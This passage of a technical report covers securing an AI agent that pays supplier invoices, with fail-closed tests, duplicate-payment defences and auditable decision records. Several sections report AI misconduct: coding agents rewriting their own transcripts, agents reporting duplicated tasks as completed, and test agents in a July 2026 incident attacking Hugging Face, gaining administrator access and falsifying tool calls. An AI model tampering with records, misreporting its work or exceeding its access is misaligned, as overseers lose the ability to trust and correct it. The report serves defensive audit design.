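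Many users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not how it would affect the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

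An approval must therefore name the exact action. "Allow the payment tool?" is too vague. The finance employee needs to see that the agent has requested a payment of 1,840.00 euros from account A to Müller Papier, at the account ending in 417, for invoice 4471, and that the account number changed yesterday. The mediation point should produce this text from the frozen request. If the agent wrote the text, it could be misled into describing a different payment from the one it was about to make. Errico cites work by Checkmarx, a security company, on attacks that forge approval prompts or make the displayed action differ from the real one.

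An approval given after a denial should cover only the denied action. In Silverlock's model, the approval specifies a fixed resource, scope and lifetime, and it cannot raise the task's authority ceiling. OpenAI lets a user select one recently denied action and approve it for one retry, which is much narrower than allowing the tool for the rest of the session. For a payment, the system would turn the approval into a single-use grant.

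Exact approvals could produce even more prompts, so the company has to decide which requests need a prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more when they decide on a whole piece of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one approval of a plan. But a plan to "pay this week's invoices" does not name a payee or an amount. The company could instead show the employee one list of the night's payments, with new bank details at the top, and bind the approval to that exact list.

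### Breaking each dependency in turn

Errico's basic test is to configure a rule that denies an action, submit that action, and verify that it does not run and that the system records the denial. Testing whether the system fails closed also requires breaking the services that the decision depends on. The company can do this with one-cent payments between its own accounts.

| What to break | Request to send | What to confirm at the bank |
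|---|---|---|
| Request format: include the amount twice, with different values | A one-cent payment | No payment, draft or reserved money |
| Policy engine: stop it, then delay its answers past the timeout | A permitted payment | Nothing happens, even when a late "allow" arrives |
| Policy copy: let it pass its maximum age | A payment that only the old policy permits | No payment |
| Log: disconnect it | A permitted payment | No payment |
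| Nonce store: disconnect it | The same permitted payment twice | Neither payment goes through |
| Human approver: leave the request unanswered | A payment that needs approval | No payment, even if someone approves after the deadline |

As in the test for other routes to the bank, the tester should confirm that a permitted payment succeeds before each break, and should rely on the bank's own records. The mediation point also has to store its denials locally while the log is down and add them to the log when the connection returns.

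After repairing each service, the tester should wait and check the bank again. Some software queues failed requests and resends them automatically, so a payment that the mediation point denied during the outage could go through an hour later without a new decision.

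## How to stop a message or permission being used twice

The company could pay invoice 4471 twice for several reasons, including software that automatically resends failed requests. Three cases need separate treatment because a defence against one may not prevent the others. In each, the company pays 3,680 euros instead of 1,840.

- **A captured message.** An intruder who can read the harness's traffic copies the finance employee's signed message, "pay invoice 4471", and sends it again a minute later. The signature is valid because the employee really did sign that message.
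- **A shared grant.** The nightly run hangs, a scheduler starts a second copy of it, and both copies hold the same signed permission to pay the invoice. They present it within milliseconds of each other, each in a new message of its own.
- **An honest retry.** The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost. The harness waits 30 seconds, assumes that the request failed and sends it again.

Only the captured message involves an attacker.

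### Recognising a copied message

In Kodathala's gateway, the user's software signs five fields together: the user identifier, the session identifier, a hash of the message text, a random nonce and the time. The hash ties the signature to that text, and the session identifier stops anyone from moving the message to another session. The nonce makes each message unique, even if the user sends the same words twice.

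The gateway first checks that the timestamp is within 300 seconds (the default) of its own clock, then verifies the signature, and then looks up the nonce. If the gateway stored nonces before verifying signatures, anyone could fill the store with junk, or use up a genuine message's nonce by putting it in a forgery.

Without the timestamp, the gateway would have to remember every nonce forever. With it, the gateway can delete old nonces, but not after only 300 seconds. Suppose the employee's clock is 300 seconds fast. She sends her message at 12:00, and it carries the time 12:05. The gateway accepts it, and would accept the same timestamp until its own clock reads 12:10. If the gateway deleted the nonce at 12:05, an intruder would have five minutes to send a copy that passed every check. If clocks may differ by 300 seconds either way, the gateway must therefore keep each nonce for

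300 + 300 = 600 seconds

At 50 messages a second, the store holds 50 × 600 = 30,000 nonces. If each is 100 bytes, they take up 3 megabytes, so a shorter period would save almost no space.

The gateway must look up and store the nonce in one atomic step, so that no other operation can come between the two. Otherwise, if two copies of a message arrive a millisecond apart and different processes handle them, the second process may look for the nonce before the first has stored it. Neither process finds the nonce, so both accept the message. Kodathala uses a "set if absent" command, which stores a value only if it is new and reports whether it did so. If two processes send the command for the same nonce, only one can succeed.

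This works only if all the gateway's processes use the same store. Kodathala warns that the single-machine version, which keeps nonces in a process's own memory, would let another process accept a copy of a message already used. A restart also erases that memory. To prevent reuse after a restart, the gateway can refuse all messages for 600 seconds, by which time every message accepted before the restart has expired.

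Two other designs avoid timestamps or nonces. *PACE* (2026) numbers its certificates and accepts one only if its number is exactly one higher than that of the last accepted certificate. An old certificate always has the wrong number, so this check does not depend on clocks. If two legitimate requests are prepared at the same moment, only one can have the next number, and the other has to start again. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human delegated a task to an agent, relies on expiry and on tying each token to one session. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, and an attacker inside the session can keep using a stolen one until it expires. *HDP* recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more, but that still leaves enough time to make a duplicate payment.

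A message nonce also doesn't prevent duplicate payments, because it protects only the employee's message. In Kodathala's system, one verified message can support many tool calls. After a single genuine "pay invoice 4471", an agent could mistakenly call the payment tool twice, and both calls would carry the right identifier.

### Tokens that work only with a key

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so an intruder who finds one in a log can use it from another machine. DPoP prevents this by requiring a signed proof with each request, which a thief who has only the token cannot produce. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449), which defines the standard, requires each proof to contain a unique identifier, the time, a hash of the token, and the request's web address and method.

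A thief could still copy a proof along with the token. Fett and colleagues require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. Servers can also store the identifier of each proof they receive and refuse repeats, but this is optional in the standard because several servers behind one address may not share a store. The company therefore cannot assume that a payment service that supports DPoP detects copied proofs.

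Someone who controls the client can also prepare proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a bank computer and copies them to another machine for later use, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by supplying an unpredictable value that each proof must include. The standard calls this value a nonce, although a client may use it in several proofs. Each proof must still have its own identifier.

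Fett and colleagues left the request body, including any tool arguments, out of the proof to keep the standard simple. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body, but a compromised proxy could decrypt the traffic and change the amount before passing it on. The payment service therefore needs a separate check on the exact contents, such as a signed fingerprint of the frozen request.

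DPoP doesn't prevent the other two kinds of double payment either. Both copies of the nightly run can use the harness's key, and each signs a new proof with a new identifier. The harness also signs a new proof with a new identifier when it retries after a timeout.

### One allowance for each payment

To stop the shared grant being used twice, the company has to record whether anyone has used it. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, keeps this record in a ledger. Once the ledger marks a token as consumed, a second use fails, even if the signature is valid and the token has not expired.

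KedgeFlow, which He and Yu published in October 2026, works out the sequence in more detail. They designed it for changes to company infrastructure, such as taking a server out of service. For invoice 4471, it would work as follows:

1. **Exact-action grant.** A component that the agent cannot influence checks the frozen request and signs a grant for it: pay 1,840 euros from account A to the account ending in 417. The grant also names the caller, the gateway that may accept it, its expiry time and the allowance it draws on.
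2. **Shared allowance.** The allowance is a record in a shared store that permits one attempt. If the company replaces the grant, the new one draws on the same allowance and the old one stops working. The company can do this only while the allowance is unclaimed.
3. **Comparison.** The gateway compares the agent's call with the grant and refuses it if anything differs. The allowance remains available, so an attacker cannot use it up by sending an altered call.
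4. **Atomic claim.** In one transaction, the gateway confirms that the allowance is unclaimed, the grant is the current one, the nonce is new and the policy has not changed. The same transaction marks the allowance and nonce as used and creates a record of the attempt.
5. **Recheck.** The gateway obtains a credential for the bank. It then checks the expiry time and policy again, and records that the payment may go out.
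6. **Dispatch.** The gateway sends the payment to the bank.
7. **Outcome.** The gateway records the bank's answer, or "unknown" if it cannot tell whether the bank paid. The allowance stays used in both cases.

The gateway claims the allowance before paying because a crash could occur between the two steps. If it paid first, a crash could leave the allowance usable for an invoice the company had already paid. If it claims first, a crash may use up the allowance and leave the invoice unpaid, but the company will find out when the supplier complains.

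Only one attempt can claim an allowance, because a claim succeeds only if the allowance is unclaimed, and the same transaction changes it to claimed. The store puts all transactions in order, so any later claim must fail. Replacing a grant also requires an unclaimed allowance. If the replacement comes first, a claim under the old grant fails because that grant no longer matches. If the claim comes first, the replacement fails. This proof assumes that nobody returns the store to an earlier state.

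It also applies to each allowance, not to each invoice. If the company's approval system creates two allowances for invoice 4471, KedgeFlow will let the agent use both. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) shows that this weakness matters in practice. One existing design, SUDP, rejected a second use of the same grant but issued a new one, based on the original confirmation, when the agent proposed the same action again. In 282 matched workflows, a version that checked only the initial authorisation let through changed parameters, reissued permissions and duplicates. A version that only tracked use stopped these but accepted actions that nobody had properly authorised.

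*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* proposes allowing only one authorisation record for each user decision. For invoices, the company could build the allowance's identifier from the supplier and invoice number. If any agent then asked for a second allowance for Müller Papier's invoice 4471, the system would find the existing one. If an invoice were paid in instalments, each instalment would need its own number.

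### What the KedgeFlow tests cover

He and Yu first tested the claim step alone. Groups of 32 or 128 callers tried at the same moment to claim 1, 8 or 32 new allowances. Across 6,560 attempts, each of the 82 allowances was claimed exactly once, and the store refused every other attempt. None of these attempts reached a target, so the test didn't measure how many payments a bank would make.

In another test, a script acting as a compromised agent sent the complete gateway 32 simultaneous calls with the same grant. One call succeeded and changed the simulated target once, and the gateway refused the other 31. This was one of twelve boundary tests that used such a script.

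| What the script tried | Number of tests | Successful claims | Changes at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on planted instructions or a forged approval | 2 | None | None |
| Changing the resource, the parameters or the grant itself, or presenting a grant meant for another gateway | 4 | None | None |
| Calling the gateway with no grant or an invalid one | 2 | None | None |
| Sending 32 calls at once with the same grant | 1 | One | One |
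| Calling again after a lost response | 1 | One | One |
| Requesting a harmful action under a deliberately loose policy | 1 | One | One |
| Contacting the target directly | 1 | None | None |

In the lost-response test, the target made the change and then returned an error, so the gateway recorded the outcome as unknown. The script tried again with a new request identifier, and the gateway refused because a new identifier did not renew the allowance. The loose-policy test shows that the method does not prevent a valid grant for the wrong action from being used once.

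All of this ran on one workstation, including the three members of the shared store, with a simulated target and made-up identities. The tests did not cover a crash, the loss of most of the store's members or a restored backup, although He and Yu read the code and found five points at which a crash could leave the gateway's record incomplete. The results support the claim logic under simultaneous requests, but they give little indication of how a payment system spread over several sites would behave when part of it failed.

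### Why one claim may not mean one payment

A claimed allowance limits what the gateway may attempt, but the bank makes the payment in a separate system, so the gateway cannot update its own store and the bank's accounts in one transaction. If the gateway claims the allowance and crashes before sending the request, the bank makes no payment. If the network delivers one request twice, the bank may pay twice.

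After a crash, the gateway's records help establish whether a request was sent. In *PACE*, a missing dispatch record means the system sent nothing. He and Yu are more cautious about their own system, because a process recorded as "claimed but not dispatched" may still be running and could send the payment a moment later. If the gateway did record permission to send, the bank may or may not have received the request.

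Checking the bank account does not always show what happened to a payment request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) compares two situations that look the same to the sender. In one, the request was lost on the way to the bank. In the other, it is waiting in a queue, and the bank will carry it out in ten minutes. The harness checks after a minute and finds no payment in either situation. If it always resends the request, it pays twice when the original was only delayed, but if it never resends, the supplier goes unpaid when the original was lost.

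Li proves that no rule based only on such checks can avoid both errors unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in transit. Let Δ be that limit and λ the longest delay before a payment appears on the account. The harness can then wait for Δ + λ after sending the request, check the account, and pay again only if the payment isn't there. For example, if the bank either carries out or drops each request within two minutes, and its statement is at most three minutes behind, the harness has to wait five minutes.

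Li also measured how agents handle these situations, using a simulation of six services, including billing and email. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six stronger models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. The rate was 56% when the original request was still in transit and 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In the last case, the agent received no error that might have prompted a check.

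In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and in 90% of those runs the agent reported the task as completed. An employee who relied on the agent's report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

Some common precautions made matters worse. Software that automatically resent failed requests reduced the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, because it repeated completed actions before the model could check them. Services that offered no way to check whether an action had completed had fewer duplicates (13%) than services that did (about 30%). Agents that couldn't check usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened, whereas agents that could check trusted the result even if it was out of date.

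Waiting helped when delays were short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait succeeded in only 84%. These figures depend on the delays Li chose to simulate, and a real bank's delays could be quite different.

### Idempotency keys and version conditions

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a payment limit to 5,000 euros is idempotent, but sending 1,840 euros is not. To make a payment idempotent, the sender attaches a unique value, called an idempotency key, to the request. The bank carries out at most one request with that key and answers any repeat with the original receipt.

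This solves the problem of the delayed request. The harness can send the payment again with the same key as often as it needs to. The bank makes the payment when the first copy arrives and recognises the others as repeats. Li's simulated billing service also rejects a reused key if the parameters have changed, so nobody can use the key for a payment of 1,840 euros to pay 18,400.

When Li made keys available for every operation that needed them, four models duplicated actions in 4% of runs instead of 28%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents omitted the key or changed it when retrying. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the agent sent the first request without a key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases, the agent gave the retry a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one,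 and both produced duplicates. It is therefore better for the payment service to create the key and keep it fixed than to leave this to the model.

The choice of what goes into the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time bucket)

A time bucket is a period such as an hour, and all requests within it get the same value. Without one, two identical payments in different months would have the same key, and the bank would ignore the second. But if a new period has begun when the harness recomputes the key after a crash, the retry gets a different key and the bank may pay twice. Two agents that pay the same invoice also produce different keys. The company could avoid both problems for invoice 4471 by using the identifier of its allowance as the key.

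Many services do not accept keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), still a draft, proposes a standard way to send them with web requests. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool server mark a tool as idempotent, but Li notes that this is only a hint. Li would like the protocol to include a standard field for keys, a way to check the status of each operation, and published limits on delays.

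With a version condition, the target makes a change only if the record is still at the version stated in the request. Suppose the agent asks the finance system to mark invoice 4471 as paid if the invoice is at version 7. The change moves the invoice to version 8, so a repeated request fails. The condition also protects against conflicts with changes the agent didn't make. If the treasurer has already settled the invoice by hand, the version no longer matches and the agent's request fails, whereas a new idempotency key would not have revealed the conflict.

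The target must check the version and make the change in one atomic step. He and Yu rate a target lower if the gateway checks the version just before sending, because the record could change in between, and lower still if the result can only be observed afterwards. A bank cannot make a payment conditional on the invoice's version, because that version is in the company's finance system. The company therefore needs a version condition for its own records and an idempotency key for the bank.

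Keys are compatible with KedgeFlow's rule that an unknown outcome never restores an allowance. The allowance determines whether the company may attempt the payment at all. After claiming it once, the payment service could resend the identical request with the same key until the bank answers. If the bank does not accept keys, the payment should remain "unknown" until someone obtains evidence from the bank.

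He and Yu accept the bank's record as evidence only if it identifies the attempt, the allowance and the grant. A matching amount is not enough, because a debit of 1,840 euros to Müller Papier could be for another invoice for the same sum. Before the company issues a new grant, it must also confirm that the original request is not still in transit.

### Tests for double payments

The company can test all this with one-cent payments between its own accounts, counting debits on the bank's statement.

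| Test | Expected answer | Expected result at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Resend the employee's signed message unchanged | The gateway refuses it as a duplicate | One payment in total |
| Resend a valid request with one field altered, such as two cents instead of one | The gateway refuses it, and the unaltered original still works afterwards | Nothing for the altered request, one payment for the original |
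| Send 32 calls at once with the same grant | The gateway accepts one and refuses 31 | One payment |
| Restart the gateway and its store, then resend the message and the grant | The gateway refuses both | No further payment |
| Restore a backup from before the payment, then resend the grant | The gateway refuses every grant issued before the restoration | No further payment |
| Drop the bank's reply and let the harness retry | With a key, the bank returns the original receipt. Without one, the gateway reports "unknown" and sends nothing more | One payment |

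The tester should set the sender's clock nearly five minutes fast, send the signed message, then resend the same message immediately and again about eight minutes later. A store that keeps nonces for only 300 seconds will pass the immediate test but fail the later one. The parallel calls should go through at least two gateway processes, because a single process could pass without a shared store.

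A restored backup is harder to handle than a restart. If the company made the backup at noon and the agent used its grant at one o'clock, the restored store shows the allowance as unclaimed. KedgeFlow's claim step compares the policy's version number with the one in the grant, so the company could invalidate all the old grants by raising the policy's number. The new number has to be higher than any used before the failure, because the backup also restores an old version number. The company should then compare the bank statement with the outstanding invoices before it issues new grants. It should keep the used grants on file, because an auditor may need to re-run the decisions.

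The lost-reply test needs a second version in which the tester delays the request instead of losing the reply. The harness times out and retries before the original request reaches the bank. An agent that checks the account before retrying will usually pass the first version but can still pay twice in the second. The tester should count the debits only after the longest possible delay has passed.

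The company also has to confirm that it can still make two separate payments that look alike. For example, two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount on the same day should produce two payments. If the bank makes only one, the key probably contains too little information to tell the invoices apart.

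## What a record must hold for a decision to be checked later

A bank statement can prove that the company paid Müller Papier only once, but not that anyone was entitled to make the payment. Suppose an auditor picks invoice 4471 from the statement a year later. By then the finance employee has left, the company has changed its payment policy several times, and the supplier uses another bank. The auditor has to answer six questions from the records:

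- What did the agent ask for?
- For whom did it ask, and how did that person's authority reach it?
- Which version of the policy applied?
- What evidence did the mediation point have?
- What did it decide, and on what grounds?
- What happened afterwards?

The same questions apply to refusals. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. Likewise, a supplier would struggle to contest an unpaid invoice unless the company could name the rule that blocked payment.

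### The record for invoice 4471

A full decision record for the payment could look like this, with invented dates and reference numbers.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What was asked | Request | R-90312, received on 14 September 2026 at 21:04:17 by the mediation point's clock |
| | Frozen action | Pay 184,000 cents from account A to supplier 212 (Müller Papier), account ending in 417, for invoice 4471 |
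| | Tool | Payment tool, version 3.2, with a fingerprint of its description |
| For whom | Person | Finance employee 31, identified by her signature on the instruction |
| | Delegation | From employee 31 to the accounts agent, with no sub-agent |
| | Task grant | Invoice run of 14 September, approved invoices only, account A, valid until midnight |
| Under which policy | Policy | Payment policy, version 12, with a fingerprint of its full text |
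| | Policy engine | Version 4.1 |
| On what evidence | Approved list | Invoice 4471 approved and unpaid at 21:04:17 |
| | Supplier register | Entry 212, account ending in 417, unchanged since March 2024 |
| | Earlier payments | 2,100 euros approved for this account in the past 30 days |
| With what decision | Answer and grounds | Allow, with the result of each rule |
| | Human approval | Not required, because the bank details were not new |
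| | Permission issued | Single-use grant G-5518, drawing on allowance 212-4471 |
| With what outcome | Dispatch | Sent to the bank at 21:04:18 |
| | Result | 1,840 euros debited, bank receipt B-77120 |
| How it fits with other records | Links | The employee's instruction, the previous request in the run, and the mediation point's signature |

The mediation point stores every field up to and including the permission before the payment is sent, then adds the outcome as a separate entry. It should never edit the first entry, because the auditor has to distinguish the facts available at the time from those that arrived later. It also leaves an "unknown" outcome unchanged and records any later evidence as another entry. A denied request has the same fields, with "not sent" as the outcome.

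### How a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues write the result of a complete audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with the policy or violated it, r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is the protection of the records against alteration. Each part requires a different property of the records, and any one can be missing while the others are present.

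| Part | Property | Auditor's question | How it could fail for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | The log contains "payment tool called" without the amount or payee |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits two denied requests that came before the payment |
| ν | Policy checkability | Can anyone determine compliance? | The log omits the date on which the bank details changed |
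| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names a sub-agent but not the agent that started it |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

A successful action can look harmless in isolation, so the record needs to include its context. In one example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was getting round the policy. A missing entry could mean either that the step never happened or that the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the beginning and end of each phase, but regard this as an open problem. For an invoice run, the closing entry could include the number of requests.

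An audit of a single rule can end in "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field missing from every record that could supply it, however many events the log contains. Suppose the policy requires a human signature for payments to new bank details, but no record includes the date the details changed. The auditor then cannot tell whether any unsigned payment broke the rule. If the 30-day total is missing, the auditor can recalculate it from the records of earlier payments.

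The framework is useful as a checklist, but Nian and colleagues did not measure how many deployed agents satisfy it. They cite a scan that found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, which is only indirect evidence about the quality of those projects' records. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, so it could set them low and call a system auditable.

If several organisations hold parts of the story, their records need a common way to refer to each other. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types of record:

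- Interaction records contain instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe what happened at the tool or service.
- Delegation records state who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records contain every change in what the agent may do, including revocation and expiry. Read in order, they show what authority the agent had at any moment.

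All four records share a task identifier, and each refers to the event before it. An auditor could follow these references from the bank's receipt back to the employee's instruction.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action record, for a calendar appointment, lists the agent, the user, the service, the operation and the permitted scope. It has no arguments, policy version, decision or outcome. If a payment record had only those fields, a reviewer could not tell whether the payment was within the 5,000-euro limit. Kuehlewind and Birkholz present the samples as placeholders, and their document, like B.'s, is only a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Their draft expires on 19 November 2026.

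### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The easiest record to obtain is the agent's transcript, the harness's saved record of messages, tool calls and results. But Li and colleagues found that the process being audited writes this transcript itself, in files that the agent's own tools can modify. An operating system's kernel, by contrast, writes its audit trail where ordinary programs cannot change it.

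With the permission safeguards switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts. Gemini CLI refused, but only because a filter rejected the form of the command. Li and colleagues also put a forged entry into saved transcripts. When the sessions resumed, all three programs loaded it as a message from the user, in all eight runs of each. For the accounts agent, a forged line showing the finance employee approving a new bank account could therefore mislead the auditor and influence the agent's next action.

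A separate reviewer does not help if the agent can write to the reviewer's records. Codex CLI's reviewing model, for example, stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to. Timestamps should also come from outside the agent, since agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

The components that enforce the decision should therefore produce the authoritative records. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, each service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. For invoice 4471, the employee's software would record the signed instruction, the mediation point would record the decision, and the bank would record the payment. A false entry in one record would conflict with the other two. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this doesn't help if a service refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes.

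The transcript can still supplement these records. Li and colleagues also want each action linked to the input that caused it. That link is harder to provide because a mediation point may be able to record that the agent read an invoice and an email, but not which of them prompted the payment.

### Running the decision again

Fatmi's boundary bases each decision on the action, the policy and the system state. To re-run the decision on invoice 4471, the auditor loads the frozen action, version 12 of the policy and the state at 21:04:17 into version 4.1 of the engine, then compares the result with the recorded "allow".

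Fixed rules always give the same answer for these inputs if nothing else affects it. Fatmi therefore recommends that the engine look nothing up over the network while it decides. If a rule depends on the time, S must include the time. Human approval changes S, and the engine then evaluates the request again, so the auditor needs the approval among the stored inputs. If the auditor reran the check with today's state, the engine would deny the payment because the invoice is no longer unpaid, but that would not mean the original decision was wrong.

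Fatmi illustrates this with a system that deferred a request to send an email. Re-running the decision with the same inputs gave "defer" again, while using a stricter policy or a changed state gave "deny". A company could likewise re-run last year's requests under a proposed policy and count how many it would have refused. The example is a single trace from one machine, so it does not show whether re-runs still work after years of software updates.

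The sample record in that trace contains fingerprints of the request and the state, the policy name "policies:v12", the decision, the time and a link to the previous record. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a supplier register from it, so the company has to keep the contents somewhere. The policy's name is weak evidence of what the policy said, because someone could edit version 12 without renaming it. The record for invoice 4471 therefore includes a fingerprint of the policy's text.

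Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Fatmi's default test used a state of 64 kilobytes. At 50 payments a night, the company would store

50 × 64 KB × 365 ≈ 1.2 GB a year

Re-running a decision and getting the recorded result shows only that the mediation point applied its rules as written, so it would not reveal a false invoice on the approved list.

Even if the provider still offers the same model, a model-based judge may give different answers to identical inputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the provider's computers do the arithmetic can change a close decision. A model-based judge also takes in more text than a fixed rule does. Codex CLI's reviewer received tool output and the agent's justification along with the proposed action, so a re-run would need all of that text. Li and colleagues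 did not test how consistently the reviewer judged the same request.

The company can treat the model's verdict as evidence and apply a fixed rule to it, such as holding any payment the model flags as suspicious. The record would then include the model's version, settings, full input and verdict. The auditor could re-run the fixed rule exactly and, if the model still exists, submit the same input to it 20 times. If it returned the recorded verdict only 11 times, the model was nearly as likely to have given a different verdict originally.

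### What investigators could establish in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

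| Question | What the investigators established | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Were the records complete? | They traced 100 random messages to their origin and concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of message activity | Most transcripts lacked some actions, so they covered only a little over 90% of that activity |
| When did each action happen? | They estimated times and checked the method against 20 exact ones | The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent |
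| Did the recorded commands really run? | At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, all small and obvious tests | Subtler falsification could have escaped them |
| Had agents altered the stored messages? | They found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successes | OpenAI made the copy after agents had gained administrator access to the storage system |
| Why did many agents stop at once? | They identified the time | The cause |

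In one falsified call, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agent had interfered with the system that executed its commands, so a different command ran. METR found no case of an agent editing the retained transcripts afterwards. A log that contains only what the agent sent and received can therefore be wrong about what ran, even if the agent cannot reach the log. For a payment, the bank's own record would expose such a substitution.

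The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the records, because they had no direct access to its infrastructure. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its findings. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary.

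Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 of computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Agents running the same model had taken part in the incident, so METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A short structured record of each decision would have let the investigators answer many basic questions without a model's interpretation, although it would not have explained the agents' reasoning.

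If records are missing, it may still be possible to attribute some text to the agent that wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as it is written. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method cannot determine whether an action complied with a policy.

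### Full records and privacy

A complete record of the invoice run contains names, bank details and perhaps confidential prices. Transcripts usually contain more. Li and colleagues found that in all 15 runs, content an agent had fetched stayed in the transcript after the task. Deleting one of the agent's saved notes did not remove its text from the transcript either.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want shared logs to be able to hold only fingerprints of conversations, with the contents stored separately under tighter control. They also want action records to refer to tool results by fingerprint. An authorised auditor would obtain the contents from the company and check them against the fingerprints. Deleting the contents later would not change the log.

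A plain fingerprint does not hide information that someone can guess. For example, there are only 500,000 possible payments of up to 5,000 euros, counted in cents, so a computer can fingerprint them all almost instantly and look for a match. The company should add a long random value to the contents before fingerprinting them, and store that value with the contents.

Anyone who can read a log of fingerprints can still learn that something happened and when. If several services receive the same task identifier, they can also combine their records about a user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when the services don't need to match their records, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it.

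The company cannot re-run a decision from fingerprints alone, so it has to decide which contents to keep. For invoice 4471, it needs the amount, the account numbers, the policy and the evidence used by the rules. It could store only a fingerprint of the email that came with the invoice, because no fixed rule uses the email's text. But if a model judged the email, the company would need the text to repeat that judgement.

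### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duty to these dates, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the legislature's reasons for the regulation.

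The EU AI Act's general logging requirements for high-risk systems cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. They do not mention policy versions, chains of delegation or re-runs, so a company could record many events for these purposes and still be unable to repeat a decision. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would.

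### Testing the records without the people

The company gives an independent person the records, the stored policies and a copy of the policy engine, but no access to staff, live systems or the agent. For each sampled decision, this person has two tasks:

1. Trace the authority from the request back to a named human, with the limits that applied at each step.
2. Re-run the decision and compare the answer and the grounds with the record.

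The company should choose the payments from the bank statement, so the sample can include any that the log missed. It should add requests that needed human approval, as well as denials, including some that testers caused deliberately and recorded outside the log. Some cases should predate the last change of policy or engine.

| Result | Example | Count as |
|---|---|---|
| The chain reaches a person and the answers match | Employee 31 started the run, and the re-run gives "allow" | Pass |
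| The chain breaks | The record names the service account but not who started the task | Failure |
| The decision is undecidable | The company deleted the supplier register as it stood that evening | Failure |
| The answers differ | The re-run denies a payment that the record shows as allowed | Failure |
| There is no record | A debit appears only on the bank statement | Failure |

A decision that fails both tasks counts as one failure, but the company should record the reasons separately because they need different repairs. If none of 60 randomly chosen decisions fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. For decisions that used a model, the reviewer should re-run the fixed rule on the model's stored verdict and report separately how often the model gives the same verdict when run again.

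## How to make tampering with the log detectable

All 60 decisions in such a sample could pass even if someone had rewritten the records beforehand. If an administrator changed both the evidence for invoice 4471 and the stored supplier register so that they matched, the re-run would still give "allow". The auditor therefore needs to know whether these are the records the mediation point originally wrote.

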